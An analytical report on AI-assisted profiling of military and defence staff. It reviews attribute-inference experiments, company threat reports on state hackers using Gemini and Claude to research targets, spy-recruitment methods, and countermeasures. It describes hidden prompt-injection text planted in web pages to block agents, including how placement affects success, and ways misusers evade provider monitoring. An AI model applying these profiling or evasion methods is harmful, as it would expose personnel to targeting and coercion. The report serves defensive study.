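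Zhang and colleagues used a conventional neural network, rather than a language model, to recognise each agent by its traffic pattern. They then guessed each person's occupation from the mix of agents that person used, with three guesses among 12 broad groups. The right group was among the three for 74% of simulated users in jobs with high exposure to AI, and for 59% across all jobs. It was among the three for 69% of 49 real people, based on which agents they preferred. Three random guesses among 12 equal groups would succeed 25% of the time. The method clearly does better than chance, but the groups are too broad to separate a naval technician from most civilian ones.

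### Broad attributes and exact identifiers

In all three studies, observers learned more about a person's characteristics than about their exact identity or what they had asked. The difference was clearest in Duan and colleagues' study, where the default model, given the records of one task, got citizenship right 58% of the time and religious belief 50%. It also had to supply 16,000 names, phone numbers, email addresses and government identifiers, and got only 34 names and one phone number right.

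A broad attribute has a few likely values, so weak clues can be enough to choose between them. A phone number has millions of possible values, and a person's shopping habits reveal almost nothing about its digits. Including identifiers such as phone numbers also lowers the overall average in this study. Without them, the model was right about 34% of the time, compared with about 23% for guessing.

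The 35 correct identifiers are not a good estimate of the risk in ordinary use, because Duan and colleagues kept personal identifiers out of the tasks. A real user who asks an agent to book a flight has to give a name. The experiment shows that a model can rarely deduce an identifier from behaviour, but it did not measure how often real tool calls contain one.

Many observers already know the person's identity. An internet provider knows who pays the bill, and an online service knows who logged in. The information they lack is a broad attribute, such as an interest in debt advice or a particular pathogen.

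Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provides a real example in which the owners were already identified. Agents there write their own posts, and each can be publicly linked to its owner's account on X. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, studied 10,659 linked pairs from the network's first week. They found that 34.6% of the agents had posted sensitive personal information about their owners, such as details of work, health or finances, that was not in the agents' public descriptions. Some of it may be wrong, since agents can make things up, but an observer could find it just by reading public posts. An official whose personal agent has access to work files could be exposed in the same way.

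### Experiments that combine several kinds of trace

The Swiss test comes closest to the documented cases, because its agents combined movement records with building registers, directories, employers' websites and social media.

*AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) tested a simpler combination, photographs from South Korea with captions. All the models had difficulty locating the photographs without captions. When captions gave explicit clues to the place, the best models located more than 45% of the photographs to within 1 km of the correct position. Vaguer captions had mixed effects and made some guesses worse, perhaps because a phrase such as "a convenience store near a subway" fits too many places.

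Duan and colleagues also found that linking the records of four tasks by the same person raised the share of correct facts from 26% to 33%. But within single tasks, showing the model the services' replies as well as the agent's requests lowered the share from 28% to 26%. The replies often included options irrelevant to the user, such as hotels they did not choose.

None of these experiments gave an agent a mix of traces like the naval technician's runs, her brother's photograph and her professional profile. They also tested inferences about individuals, whereas an observer of the port wants to know whether a ship has sailed. After a voyage, researchers could test whether an agent can infer the departure from traces left by consenting crew members and their families. They would need to include crews that stayed in port, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by always reporting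 a departure.

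## Observed use of language models to research defence staff

Foreign intelligence services do not publish their methods, so most public knowledge of how they use language models comes from the companies that run the models. These companies can read what suspicious accounts asked for, but they often cannot follow an operation once it moves to email or a messaging app. Their reports are therefore better evidence of what a group wanted to know than of what it did with the answers.

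### Four groups that used Gemini

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes four hacking groups that used Gemini, Google's language model, in late 2025 to research people and organisations.

| Group | What it asked Gemini for | What Google saw afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| UNC2970, backed by North Korea | Profiles of high-value targets; information on large defence and cybersecurity companies, including technical job roles and salaries | No particular approach that Google linked to these requests, though the group regularly poses as corporate recruiters |
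| UNC6418, origin unknown | Account credentials and email addresses | A phishing campaign against all of those accounts shortly afterwards, focused on Ukraine and the defence sector |
| TEMP.Hex, based in China | Detailed information on particular people, including some in Pakistan, and on separatist organisations | No direct attack resulting from the research, but similar targets in Pakistan soon appeared in the group's campaign |
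| APT42, backed by Iran | Official email addresses, research on possible business partners, and a persona or pretext to suit a target's biography | Nothing about whether any target replied |

The link between requests to Gemini and later attacks is strongest for UNC6418, which later attacked every account it had asked Gemini about. But Google does not say whether Gemini supplied any of the addresses, or whether an ordinary search engine would have worked as well. TEMP.Hex may have chosen its later targets because of what Gemini compiled, or it may already have been interested in such people.

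The North Korean group asked about roles and salaries, as any job seeker might, and Google notes that such questions blur the line between routine professional research and malicious reconnaissance. The answers would help a fake recruiter offer a believable job and salary. APT42 already had its target's biography and wanted a story to go with it, so it used the model after someone had collected the traces.

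Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in February that it had not yet seen government-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". It had found one tool that was supposed to create and run autonomous agents, but no evidence that attackers were using such abilities. Three months earlier, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) had announced a new phase of AI misuse, but this referred to malware that changes its behaviour while running, not to research on people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published in October, similarly describes attackers who "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster but gain no new offensive ability from the company's models.

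### Automated profiling since February 2026

Later reports describe more ambitious requests. According to the May edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), attackers asked models for detailed organisational charts of large companies, especially their finance, internal security and human resources departments. One attacker tried to learn the make and model of a high-value target's computer and asked the language model for photographs of the person using it. Google does not say whether the language model found any. It also describes agents that worked through several steps with little supervision. These agents looked for weaknesses in the networks of a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform, not for information about their staff.

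The first detailed public evidence of automated aggregation came in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Three of them collected public information about governments, armed forces or their staff.

In the first, someone linked to Iran used Anthropic's Claude to build and run a system that profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora, including some in the Israeli government. The user supplied a list of targets, and the system added what it could find in public sources. The experiment by Chen and colleagues, whose agent also started from names, is a fair model of this task. Anthropic does not report how accurate the profiles were or what the user did with them.

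The second operation concerned the US Navy. Another user linked to Iran compiled what Anthropic calls targeting handbooks on American naval forces in the region, using software written with Claude's help. The material included:

- a roster of US personnel, taken from the captions of public military photographs
- identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast
- scripts for requesting commercial satellite images
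- a list of public websites that exposed naval movements
- research on weaknesses in shipboard communications equipment

This resembles the fictional carrier scenario that GAO's staff wrote a year earlier. Military photographers and press offices usually write such captions, not the sailors. The handbooks also fit the Los Angeles Times account of how Iran combined public traces with satellite imagery during the war. But Anthropic does not say whether the handbooks located any ship correctly, or whether anyone used them to choose a target.

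The third operation was the most autonomous. A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, ran thirteen agents on a fixed schedule. They downloaded material from public US military and government websites, such as contract postings, and from social media accounts. Other software summarised and scored the results and delivered them as digests. Anthropic cites this as a case of collection with no human in the loop. Two of the operators were undergraduates, so the work evidently did not require a large or experienced staff. However, the material Anthropic lists is mostly military doctrine, official publications and defence news, and Anthropic does not say that the agents built profiles of individuals.

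Since Google's judgement in February, companies have seen only parts of automated aggregation. The Iranian profiling system combined information about people whom a human had already chosen. The Chinese agents ran unattended but mainly collected documents. Neither case involved an agent that picked its own targets or worked out something like the invented technician's sailing date from scattered traces. Anthropic notes that humans still chose the targets and reviewed the results across the hacking operations it studied.

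The consequences of a Russian espionage operation in the same report are better documented. The hackers used AI to gather public information and build target lists for phishing. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, and military drone makers. They copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

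These hackers started with public traces, but also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. They then combined stolen guest records with data from guests' devices to pick out officials and drone makers. This method can identify even officials who post nothing online, because they still have to give hotels their names. Anthropic notes that Microsoft described the same hotel method in July 2026, which gives this part of the account some support from a second company.

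### Hacking has become more autonomous than profiling

Reports of autonomous hacking go further. CyberInsider describes a case from Google's September 2026 report in which a financially motivated attacker used several agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a further case in November, in which agents compared software before and after security updates, worked out which flaw each update had fixed, wrote code to exploit it and carried out the attack. Google's analysts believe this was the first intrusion without a human at any stage. The victims appear to have been French media, entertainment and education websites, and nothing suggests that the agents profiled anyone.

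Software that can plan and carry out a break-in unattended should also be able to search the web for several hundred names unattended. The lack of a similar announcement about profiling probably reflects what security companies investigate more than the difficulty of the task. Victims of break-ins call these companies for help, but people may never find out that an agent has combined their public traces.

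Anthropic's researchers built evaluations of how well models can locate people from fragmentary information, and Anthropic reports that models are making consistent progress on these simulated tasks. Simulations cannot show whether a foreign intelligence service would succeed, but these results make it less likely that limited ability is holding such services back.

### Lower costs for intelligence offices

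The observed cases mostly support the view that language models reduce the labour needed for research that intelligence services already did. Anthropic describes a Chinese office that gathers intelligence on religious affairs. The work once occupied many teams of analysts, but a single office with an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals and Tibetan Buddhist organisations, and its report templates had a section for leverage that officials could use against each person.

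These people were not defence staff, but the same process would work on people who are. If each investigation covered one person, an office that completed 2,000 a month would need about eight days to investigate all 519 people whom The i Paper found at British military sites. Anthropic does not report how accurate the investigations were, so the results might be shallow or wrong.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient, but not fundamentally changing whom governments target. Targeting may change more among defence staff, since a large fall in cost could make junior technicians worth researching for the first time.

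### Recruitment through job adverts and professional networks

On 3 June 2026, the FBI and the domestic security services of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand jointly warned that Chinese military intelligence was recruiting through professional networks and job websites. MI5's *Five Eyes Joint Bulletin* (2026) names the agencies, whose countries form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The agencies called the joint notice unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, ‘Five Eyes’ Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat* (2026). The Chinese embassy in London denied the allegations and accused the alliance of global espionage, CPO Magazine reports.

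The full text, published as the Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets*, sets out how the approach usually works:

1. Intelligence officers or their associates pose as a consultancy, think tank or recruitment firm outside China. They advertise for defence or foreign policy analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork.
2. They rank the CVs they receive by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information.
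3. They may hold an online interview, in which they ask military applicants about their role, unit, home base or ship.
4. They ask for a trial report on a topic such as defence in the Indo-Pacific.
5. They explain that the client needs more privileged information, and usually move the conversation to an encrypted app. They pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars for each report.

An advert saves the recruiter much of the work that the profiling experiments measured, because applicants identify themselves, supply their career histories and answer questions about their units. The recruiter does not have to find anyone's pseudonymous account or buy their data. The agencies warn that even unclassified answers can be combined with more sensitive reporting to form a full operational picture (the mosaic effect). They also say that they have identified people who took part, and that some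 of these cases led to prosecutions, lost jobs or withdrawn clearances.

The bulletin does not mention AI. A language model could easily rank CVs or write adverts, but the agencies do not say how the recruiters do these tasks. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a second Five Eyes statement, on 22 June, warned that advanced AI models would probably increase the risk of cyberattacks in the coming months. That warning does not show that the recruiters use AI.

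The Canadian text lists spelling and grammatical mistakes among the signs of a fake recruiter. Such mistakes are still a reason for suspicion, but Google's February report describes attackers who use language models to remove them and to keep up believable conversations over many messages. Fluent writing is therefore no longer a reason to trust an advert.

Anthropic's September report describes a recruitment operation in which the role of AI is much clearer. Someone working in Chinese, whose priorities matched those of Chinese state security, wanted information on Uyghur units that had recently joined Syria's new army. The operator collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels without using Claude, then used Claude to turn them into profiles identifying people who had money troubles, were separated from their families or had lost faith in their cause.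 The profiles also listed who still had relatives in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, which would give Chinese security services a way to coerce them.

The operator then approached people who might have access to the units and offered them money for reports. Claude drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, translated the replies as they arrived and played an expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude did the work of a translator and a regional specialist as well as an analyst. Claude declined some requests, including help with covert interrogation.

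Anthropic does not say whether anyone agreed to report on the units. It suspects that a case officer was meant to take over the contacts, and it believes, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor. Even so, one person used a language model for nearly every stage of an attempt to recruit sources on a military unit, from choosing vulnerable people to conversing with them. The traces came from group chats, where people may write more freely about debts and family than on a professional profile.

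### Activists and criminals

People without government backing have built similar tools. In spring 2026, one French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 organisations. The activist then built a search engine from tens of millions of stolen records, including national health identifiers and data from justice systems. Anyone who found it on the dark web could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement.

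Claude contributed to the search engine mainly by helping to write the software, not by matching records to people. Anthropic does not say how many officials were in the data or how often a search returned the wrong person. Errors seem likely, because a search by name across merged leaks can attach one person's court record to someone else with the same name. Identification numbers would prevent some of these mistakes, but only where both sets of records contain them.

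In a criminal case from 2025, the model did more of the interpretation. ASIS International describes a user of a Russian-speaking forum who had Claude analyse stolen records of people's web browsing. The profiles it produced ranked each victim's interests and described patterns in their behaviour. Anthropic (2025) lists the case under fraud, and nothing indicates that the victims were officials. But the same analysis of a defence clerk's browsing could reveal information that could be used to coerce them.

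The recruitment website that used AI to gather contact details for ICE staff involved officials, but it was a commercial service. None of these three cases has a measured error rate. They show that people outside governments can compile profiles on a large scale, but not that the profiles are accurate.

### What the companies cannot see

Each company sees only the requests made through its own service. Google's May report describes a Chinese group that overlaps notably with TEMP.Hex and used software to pool accounts at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. If such a group sent each company a third of its questions about an officer, all three might fail to recognise that they were helping to build a profile. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. In June 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that it was "only one part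 of the world of AI" and welcomed its competitors' reports for that reason. Some attackers also use stolen access keys, as the French-speaking activist did for a month, which makes their requests appear to come from a legitimate customer.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so they cannot show how common profiling is. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse over a year, but that dataset leaves out everyone the company failed to catch. Outsiders can rarely check the conversations behind a report or the evidence for blaming a particular government.

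Profiling is probably harder for AI companies to notice than hacking. A request for code that steals passwords is suspicious whoever makes it, but a request to summarise an engineer's career could come from a recruiter, a journalist or a spy. Companies are therefore likely to miss a larger share of profiling operations than of hacking operations, especially when the profiling concerns only a few people.

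Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where no company can monitor its use. Klein told Axios that some users had moved to such models after Anthropic's safeguards hindered them. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a national surveillance system that writes intelligence dossiers on phone users, but the finished system runs on local models, so banning his account did not stop it. Kimi K3's results in Wen and Li's test suggest that open-weight models are good enough for this work. An intelligence service with classified targets has another reason to run its own model, since an American company could learn from the service's questions whom it is interested in.

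In September 2026, John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said it was safe to assume that all threat actors were using AI in some way, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. That is a reasonable assumption for a defender, but it covers everything from translating an email to running a team of agents, and doesn't show how many groups use AI to profile defence staff.

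A lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody uses language models to research defence staff. Suppose five foreign services each ran an automated search for the crews of a rival navy, and each had an independent one in five chance of being caught and described in public. The chance that no report appeared would still be 33%. A service that ran its own model on its own computers would have almost no chance of appearing in an AI company's report.

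## What personnel, employers and platforms can do

People profiled by a foreign intelligence service can't count on an AI company to warn them, but they can reduce what any model would find, with help from their employers and the platforms they use. Researchers have tested two of these measures against language models, rewriting text and planting hidden instructions in web pages. For most of the others, including privacy settings and device bans, the best evidence is what journalists could still find after the measures were in place.

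### Settings, delays and separate accounts

A private profile is the easiest protection for someone who logs runs, and according to Bourdon it would have prevented most of his and Schirer's work. Many people use only some of the privacy settings. ASIS International's *Check Your Privacy Settings* describes how a Swedish newspaper followed more than 1,400 workouts by seven bodyguards over a year. Sweden's security police stressed that the guards had shared the data themselves, without making full use of the app's settings, and that nobody had leaked it.

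Delayed posting protects information that soon goes out of date. If the French officer had uploaded his run two weeks late, nobody could have used it to find the Charles de Gaulle on the day he ran. A delay does not protect a bodyguard's home address, which stays the same. It does little to protect a submariner, because the log still shows the dates of his runs and the gap between them.

Keeping accounts separate makes them harder to combine. Chen and colleagues found that personal pages often link to the owner's accounts elsewhere, and that many people reuse a distinctive username or picture. An agent can follow such links without inferring anything. Without them, it has to match accounts by their content, which works poorly for people who post little. Lermen and colleagues suggest that pseudonymous users ask whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts. This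 test is sensible but hard to apply to oneself, because people seldom remember everything they have posted.

Removing personal data from brokers' lists is slow because many companies sell similar records. If a sailor persuades one broker to delete her record, competitors probably still have near copies, and the first broker may collect the same facts again from public records.

Asking the original publisher to remove information can achieve more. When Chen and colleagues' agent profiled volunteers, three quarters of them found information that someone had published without their consent, and all of these felt they had no control over it. The researchers helped several volunteers use the agent's report to request deletion of personal data under the legal right to erasure. The publishers removed the pages, and copies elsewhere came down too. Chen and colleagues give no success rate, so these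 cases show only that such requests can work.

### Rewriting text to remove clues

Someone who wants to keep posting can have a language model rewrite the text first. In a common method, one model guesses the writer's age, city or job, another rewrites the passages the guesses relied on, and the two repeat this until the guesses fail. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines rewriting with a technique that makes models refuse to guess. On open-source models, the accuracy of the guesses fell from about 50% to below 5%. Some of that protection may fail against a different model or a human reader, because a refusal leaves the remaining clues in the text.

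An agent that can search the web is harder to defeat, because it can use details that standard lists of personal attributes leave out. Li and colleagues built a system called AURA to deal with this. It first uses a model with web search to find the details in a text that could identify the speaker. It then masks those passages, writes several sets of replacements and keeps the set that reveals least, breaking ties in favour of the one that loses less content.

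AURA and other methods were tested on the 53 interview transcripts that agents had already linked to someone. Three models then tried to identify the speakers again. The last column of the table gives the share of useful content that survived, measured by how often both a fact about the speaker and a point from the interview could still be recovered.

| Method | Transcripts identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
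|---|---|---|
| Masking names and similar terms | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 97% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87% |
| Earlier method of repeated guessing and rewriting | 10 to 12 | 66% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each transcript | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

The detailed instructions protected people less than the brief ones, probably because they also told the model what to preserve. AURA did better largely because it chose the details separately for each transcript. When it looked only for eight standard attributes, such as age and occupation, attackers identified 3 to 14 speakers. The sample is small, so even a result of 0 out of 53 is compatible with a true identification rate of about 5%.

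Wen and Li got weaker results from simpler methods, which they tested on 143 of their invented interviews whose subjects at least one model had identified. With the text unaltered, 12 model configurations named the right person 75% of the time on average. Masking names lowered this to 62%, and paraphrasing the masked text lowered it to 46%. Deleting passages that a small trained model flagged as risky lowered it to 35%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34%, but Kimi K3 still named the right person 57% of the time. Some models detected the resulting contradictions but treated them as transcription errors.

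False details can also harm other people. Wen and Li warn that a defence which sends an attacker to an unrelated person shifts the harm instead of removing it. A bodyguard who invents a different home town for his forum account might direct a hostile service to someone who lives there.

Rewriting also requires trust in whoever runs the model. An official who pastes a draft into a commercial chatbot gives the original to the company that runs it. In Li and colleagues' test, AURA worked about as well with open-weight models, which an employer could run on its own computers, as with GPT-4.1. *GRASP* (2026) trains one small model to rewrite text and check the result locally. However, *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that existing methods of this kind tend to ruin a text's usefulness when they run on smaller models.

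These tools are most useful to an engineer who posts on forums or a laboratory that publishes interviews with its staff. They can't withdraw old posts that others have copied, and they don't protect against what a logged run or a photograph reveals.

### Text planted to confuse agents

The owner of a web page can also hide instructions in it that a language model reads but people do not see, such as a request not to repeat a phone number on the page. This is a defensive use of prompt injection, a technique attackers use to hijack AI systems. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that many websites contain such instructions, meant to protect personal information.

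*Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures* (2024) reports that planted text reduced a language model's success at extracting email addresses to zero, though older software that does not follow instructions still found them. But in tests by Chen and colleagues, the same approach blocked at most 0.23% of attempts by their profiling agent, which splits the work into small steps.

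In *PIIGuard*, Liu, Zha and Chen (2026) used software to improve the planted text over many rounds, keeping the versions that worked best. They tested it on invented news pages, each with a reporter's name, phone number, email address and postal address.

| How the model received the page | Contact details protected |
|---|---|
| Page code supplied directly, no planted text | 0% to 1.5% |
| Page code supplied directly, planted text | 97% to 100% |
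| Live web browsing, no planted text | 5.5% to 15.5% |
| Live web browsing, planted text | 6% to 100% |
| Another model cleaned the page first, planted text | 10.5% to 86% |

Protection during live browsing varied widely, depending mainly on where the text sat in the page. Text in the footer protected 76.5% of details from one model and all of them from another, whereas text in the page's metadata protected almost nothing, probably because browsing tools strip it out. The near-perfect scores are therefore a poor guide to how well the text protects against an agent that fetches pages itself, and an even poorer guide when an adversary expects it.

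Hidden instructions planted on a web page might still stop a casual user of an ordinary chatbot. They can't protect a technician whose details are on her employer's staff page unless the employer adds them, and they have no effect on copies of those details elsewhere. Criminals also use hidden instructions, so developers have good reason to make their agents ignore them. If developers succeed, this defence will be weaker.

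### Why one careful person is not enough

Hiding one person's traces protects a fact only if nobody else reveals it, as the invented naval technician's brother did with the month of her return. The problem is worse for secrets that a whole crew shares. If 190 of 200 sailors hid their runs, the other ten could still leave matching gaps in their public running records when the ship sailed. Le Monde inferred a submarine patrol from only three such gaps and a few other clues. A measure that 95% of a crew follows may therefore protect most of their home addresses without hiding the ship's departure.

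A late change to privacy settings can itself create a trace. If a dozen sailors made their profiles private in the same week, an observer already following them might suspect a departure. These settings work better when people apply them on joining and don't change them afterwards.

Relatives need the same advice, but an employer cannot order them to follow it. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the armed services have family readiness groups that teach relatives about operations security, and the Pentagon publishes illustrated guides to the settings on fitness trackers, social media and dating apps. GAO did not measure whether families who receive this advice post differently.

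### Rules on devices and identities

In 2018 the Pentagon banned location software on phones, watches and fitness bands in combat zones. It warned in a memo, quoted by ASIS International, that such software could expose "personal information, locations, routines and numbers" of personnel. Reporters later found workouts online from US bases in the Middle East, which suggests that the ban did not keep everyone's runs offline, although some of the users may have been contractors or had permission. The ban also did not cover home ports such as the invented technician's.

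France has had similar trouble with its phone ban at Île Longue, which may not have kept out smartwatches, and with its regular reminders to sailors. A rule that guards enforce at a gate probably works better than one that sailors have to remember, provided the guards also check for smartwatches.

Other measures concern identities. Britain, for example, has told defence staff to remove their clearances from professional profiles. Australia's falling figures suggest that people follow such advice. In January 2025, the Israeli military barred the media from showing the full names and faces of soldiers up to the rank of colonel in interviews about combat. It did so because reservists travelling abroad faced possible prosecution over the war in Gaza. The rule cannot control what soldiers post themselves.

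Privacy settings cannot stop a roadside camera from reading a number plate. Officials at US Transportation Command told DefenseScoop that they were protecting the context around data on military movements, so that a sighting of a vehicle reveals less about its purpose. They were also spreading operations across more ports and airfields, and wanted to work more closely with local governments and private companies. They gave no evidence of how well these measures work.

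### GAO's findings on training and assessments

GAO examined the five US armed services and five other military bodies, including the National Security Agency and Special Operations Command. Nine of the ten had training materials that did not consistently cover digital risks in all the relevant security areas. Of the 36 training documents, 24 discussed digital profiles, but 19 of those were from operations security courses. No training on insider threats or on the protection of weapons technology covered the subject. US Cyber Command could not show GAO any evidence of its security training.

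These counts are weak evidence of how staff behave. GAO began by checking whether a document discussed at least one relevant term, such as "social media", and did not test what staff remembered or did differently after a course.

Eight of the ten had not carried out all four security assessments that Pentagon rules require. The assessments cover OPSEC, the physical protection of personnel, insider threats, and mission assurance, which means keeping essential functions running.

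| Part of the US military | Assessments GAO could confirm |
|---|---|
| Marine Corps, Special Operations Command | All four |
| Army, Air Force, Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | OPSEC only |
| Cyber Command, National Security Agency, Defense Intelligence Agency | None, for lack of evidence |
| Navy, Space Force | None; both cited limited resources |

GAO's summary states that most of the ten focused only on OPSEC, but its detailed findings name only three that did. Half of the ten had no confirmed assessment of any kind. The completed assessments looked at the right problems. For example, one at a Marine Corps air station in 2024 identified public affairs and social media as critical issues.

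Responsibility was also unclear among five central Pentagon offices. Two had no policy on the risks of public digital information, and the other three had narrow ones. One memo bars staff from using personal email for official business involving sensitive information but does not cover hotel reservations or travel orders on personal devices. When GAO asked an official in charge of mission assurance about the problem, the official referred it to the chief information officer's staff, who referred it to the intelligence and security office.

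GAO made 12 recommendations, and the Pentagon accepted 11 in full. It only partly accepted the other, which called for a review of its policies, because it has limited authority over what staff do in their own time and on their own devices. GAO replied that officials had not asked their lawyers where those limits lay, and that better policy could at least change what the department itself publishes. In May 2026, GAO still listed all 12 recommendations as open, meaning it had not confirmed that the Pentagon had carried them out, although work on some may have begun.

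### Press releases and authorised audits

Employers have the most control over their own publications. GAO describes public affairs staff as often the first line of defence against aggregation. But deciding how to reduce the risk is an OPSEC manager's job, so the two need to work together. Yet the Pentagon's instruction on official social media does not mention the office that oversees OPSEC.

Press offices also need to check each release against earlier ones. A notice that the invented technician has joined a particular ship looks harmless until someone reads it alongside an older one about her sonar course. The Iranian user who compiled a roster of US personnel from photograph captions combined published details in this way. Chen and colleagues suggest that announcements leave out full names or use initials where the context allows, which would make such a roster harder to build. A press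 office could also have an agent compare each draft with the archive and list what they reveal together. No published test shows how many dangerous combinations such a review would catch.

An employer can also have its own staff profiled, with their permission, to see what an adversary would find. The Army's Threat Systems Management Office already profiles units on request, using public and commercial information. Agents would make it affordable to profile individuals. At Chen and colleagues' cost of less than $3 a profile, auditing all 5,000 people at a base would cost under $15,000, not counting the time people spend checking the results.

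Such audits also carry risks. About 80% of Chen and colleagues' volunteers supported the audit after seeing the results, but an employee may find it hard to refuse a request from a superior. A finished profile also puts in one place the information an adversary would otherwise have to collect, and it may reveal a debt or an illness that the employer has no right to know about. Giving the full report only to the person concerned would reduce both of these risks. A short report does not prove that someone is safe, because researchers have not measured how much these agents miss.

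### Platforms and publishers

A platform's default settings apply to everyone who never changes them. A private default would have protected most of the French Strava users whom Le Monde followed, and Waltz's Venmo contacts, without any staff training. Companies may resist private defaults because shared activity helps attract users.

Lermen and colleagues recommend that platforms limit how fast anyone can retrieve user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. They call this the most effective short-term measure but did not test it. These limits should work best against searches of a whole forum, which require collecting thousands of users' posts. An agent that profiles one person may read only a dozen or so pages across many sites, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary browsing.

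Publishers can also remove metadata from files automatically. Chen and colleagues' agent collected 49 PDF files and 49 images in one set of tests. Fifteen of the PDFs exposed an author's name, and seven of the images kept details such as the creator, the camera model or the location. Removing these details takes little effort, but a model may still recognise the place in the picture. Chen and colleagues also propose that platforms link a person's profiles on different services only with permission. They did not test any of the measures they suggest for publishers.

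Deleting a post may not remove the information in it from AI tools. The same researchers reviewed the policies of ten large social media platforms with AI features and found that half explicitly use what people publish as material for language models. In some incidents, AI search tools still showed a profile, including phone numbers, after the person had deleted the original posts. The researchers reported the problems to the platforms, but only one indicated that it intended to act.

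### Laws on data sales and home addresses

In January 2025, the US Justice Department issued a rule that prohibits or restricts sales of government-related data and bulk sensitive personal data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, and to people linked to those countries. The rule covers any amount of data that a seller markets as being about military personnel, so a broker could not lawfully sell a list like Duke's to a Chinese company.

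Pentagon officials told GAO that the rule does not restrict sales within the United States or to foreign buyers with no ties to a country of concern. It would still have allowed a sale to the Duke team when they posed as a customer in Singapore. The rule requires American sellers to make other foreign customers promise not to pass the data on to a country of concern, but a front company could break that promise. The rule also does little to restrict data that a foreign company collects and sells abroad.

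Other laws protect home addresses. In 2020 a gunman killed Daniel Anderl, the son of federal judge Esther Salas, at the family's home in New Jersey. The state then passed Daniel's Law, which lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that companies stop disclosing their home addresses. A 2022 federal law gives federal judges and their families similar rights and forbids data brokers from selling their personal information. Neither law covers soldiers or laboratory staff as a group.

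To use such a law, a judge usually has to tell every company that holds their address which address to remove. Attacks on judges are also too rare for a simple before-and-after count to show whether the law has prevented any.

### Secrecy and the scrutiny of officials

Measures that hide officials from foreign intelligence services can also hide them from reporters. Bourdon and Schirer used runs logged by Putin's guards to show that his protection service had worked at a palace he denies owning. Strict limits on bulk access to such data could have prevented that investigation and many of those that exposed the dangers of fitness apps. Agencies can also use safety as a reason to discourage criticism. The Department of Homeland Security responded to press reports by threatening to prosecute people who publish its officers' private details.

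Defenders of these measures reply that the public needs to know what officials do in office, but seldom needs to know where they live. Voters can judge a minister's contracts and meetings without knowing which school the minister's children attend. The rules can reflect this distinction. Pentagon guidance allows information to be withheld only if releasing it would harm national security or threaten service members' safety or privacy, or if a law or regulation authorises withholding it. The federal law on judges' addresses exempts news reports and other speech on matters of public concern.

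Sometimes, though, an official's address is itself newsworthy. A New Jersey journalist, Charles Kratovil, discovered that the police director of New Brunswick lived about two hours' drive from the city. The director invoked Daniel's Law to stop him from publishing the street address. In 2025 the state's supreme court upheld the law in Kratovil's case but accepted that the public had an interest in knowing which town the director lived in. That seems a workable compromise, because readers could learn that the director lived far away without learning the street address.

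Hiding names is harder to justify when people dispute who did something. If soldiers are accused of a war crime, an investigation has to establish who they are, and leaving out a street address doesn't resolve the conflict between protecting them and identifying them. A rule like Israel's is easier to defend if an independent court can still obtain the names withheld from the public.

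## What model developers can do

A company that runs a language model can interrupt someone who is using it to build a profile, which no employer or privacy setting can do. But the company first has to recognise what the user is doing, and each step can look like ordinary research. To work out when the invented naval technician's ship sailed, an observer might ask a model to summarise a running log, list the ships that carry one type of sonar and translate the caption on a family photograph. A running coach, a student and a grandparent abroad might ask for the same things. A filter that checks each request separately can't detect the profile, because only the combination of requests is sensitive.

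Making the filter stricter helps little. If the requests used to build a harmful profile look the same as ordinary ones, the filter flags both at the same rate, so a filter that catches twice as many spies also blocks twice as many students. Google Threat Intelligence Group had this problem with the North Korean hackers whose questions about defence jobs were hard to distinguish from routine professional research.

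### What the usage policies prohibit

Four large American developers publish rules relevant to profiling. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most detailed. Its current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) predates most of the experiments with agents. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, now publishes its rules as SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026).

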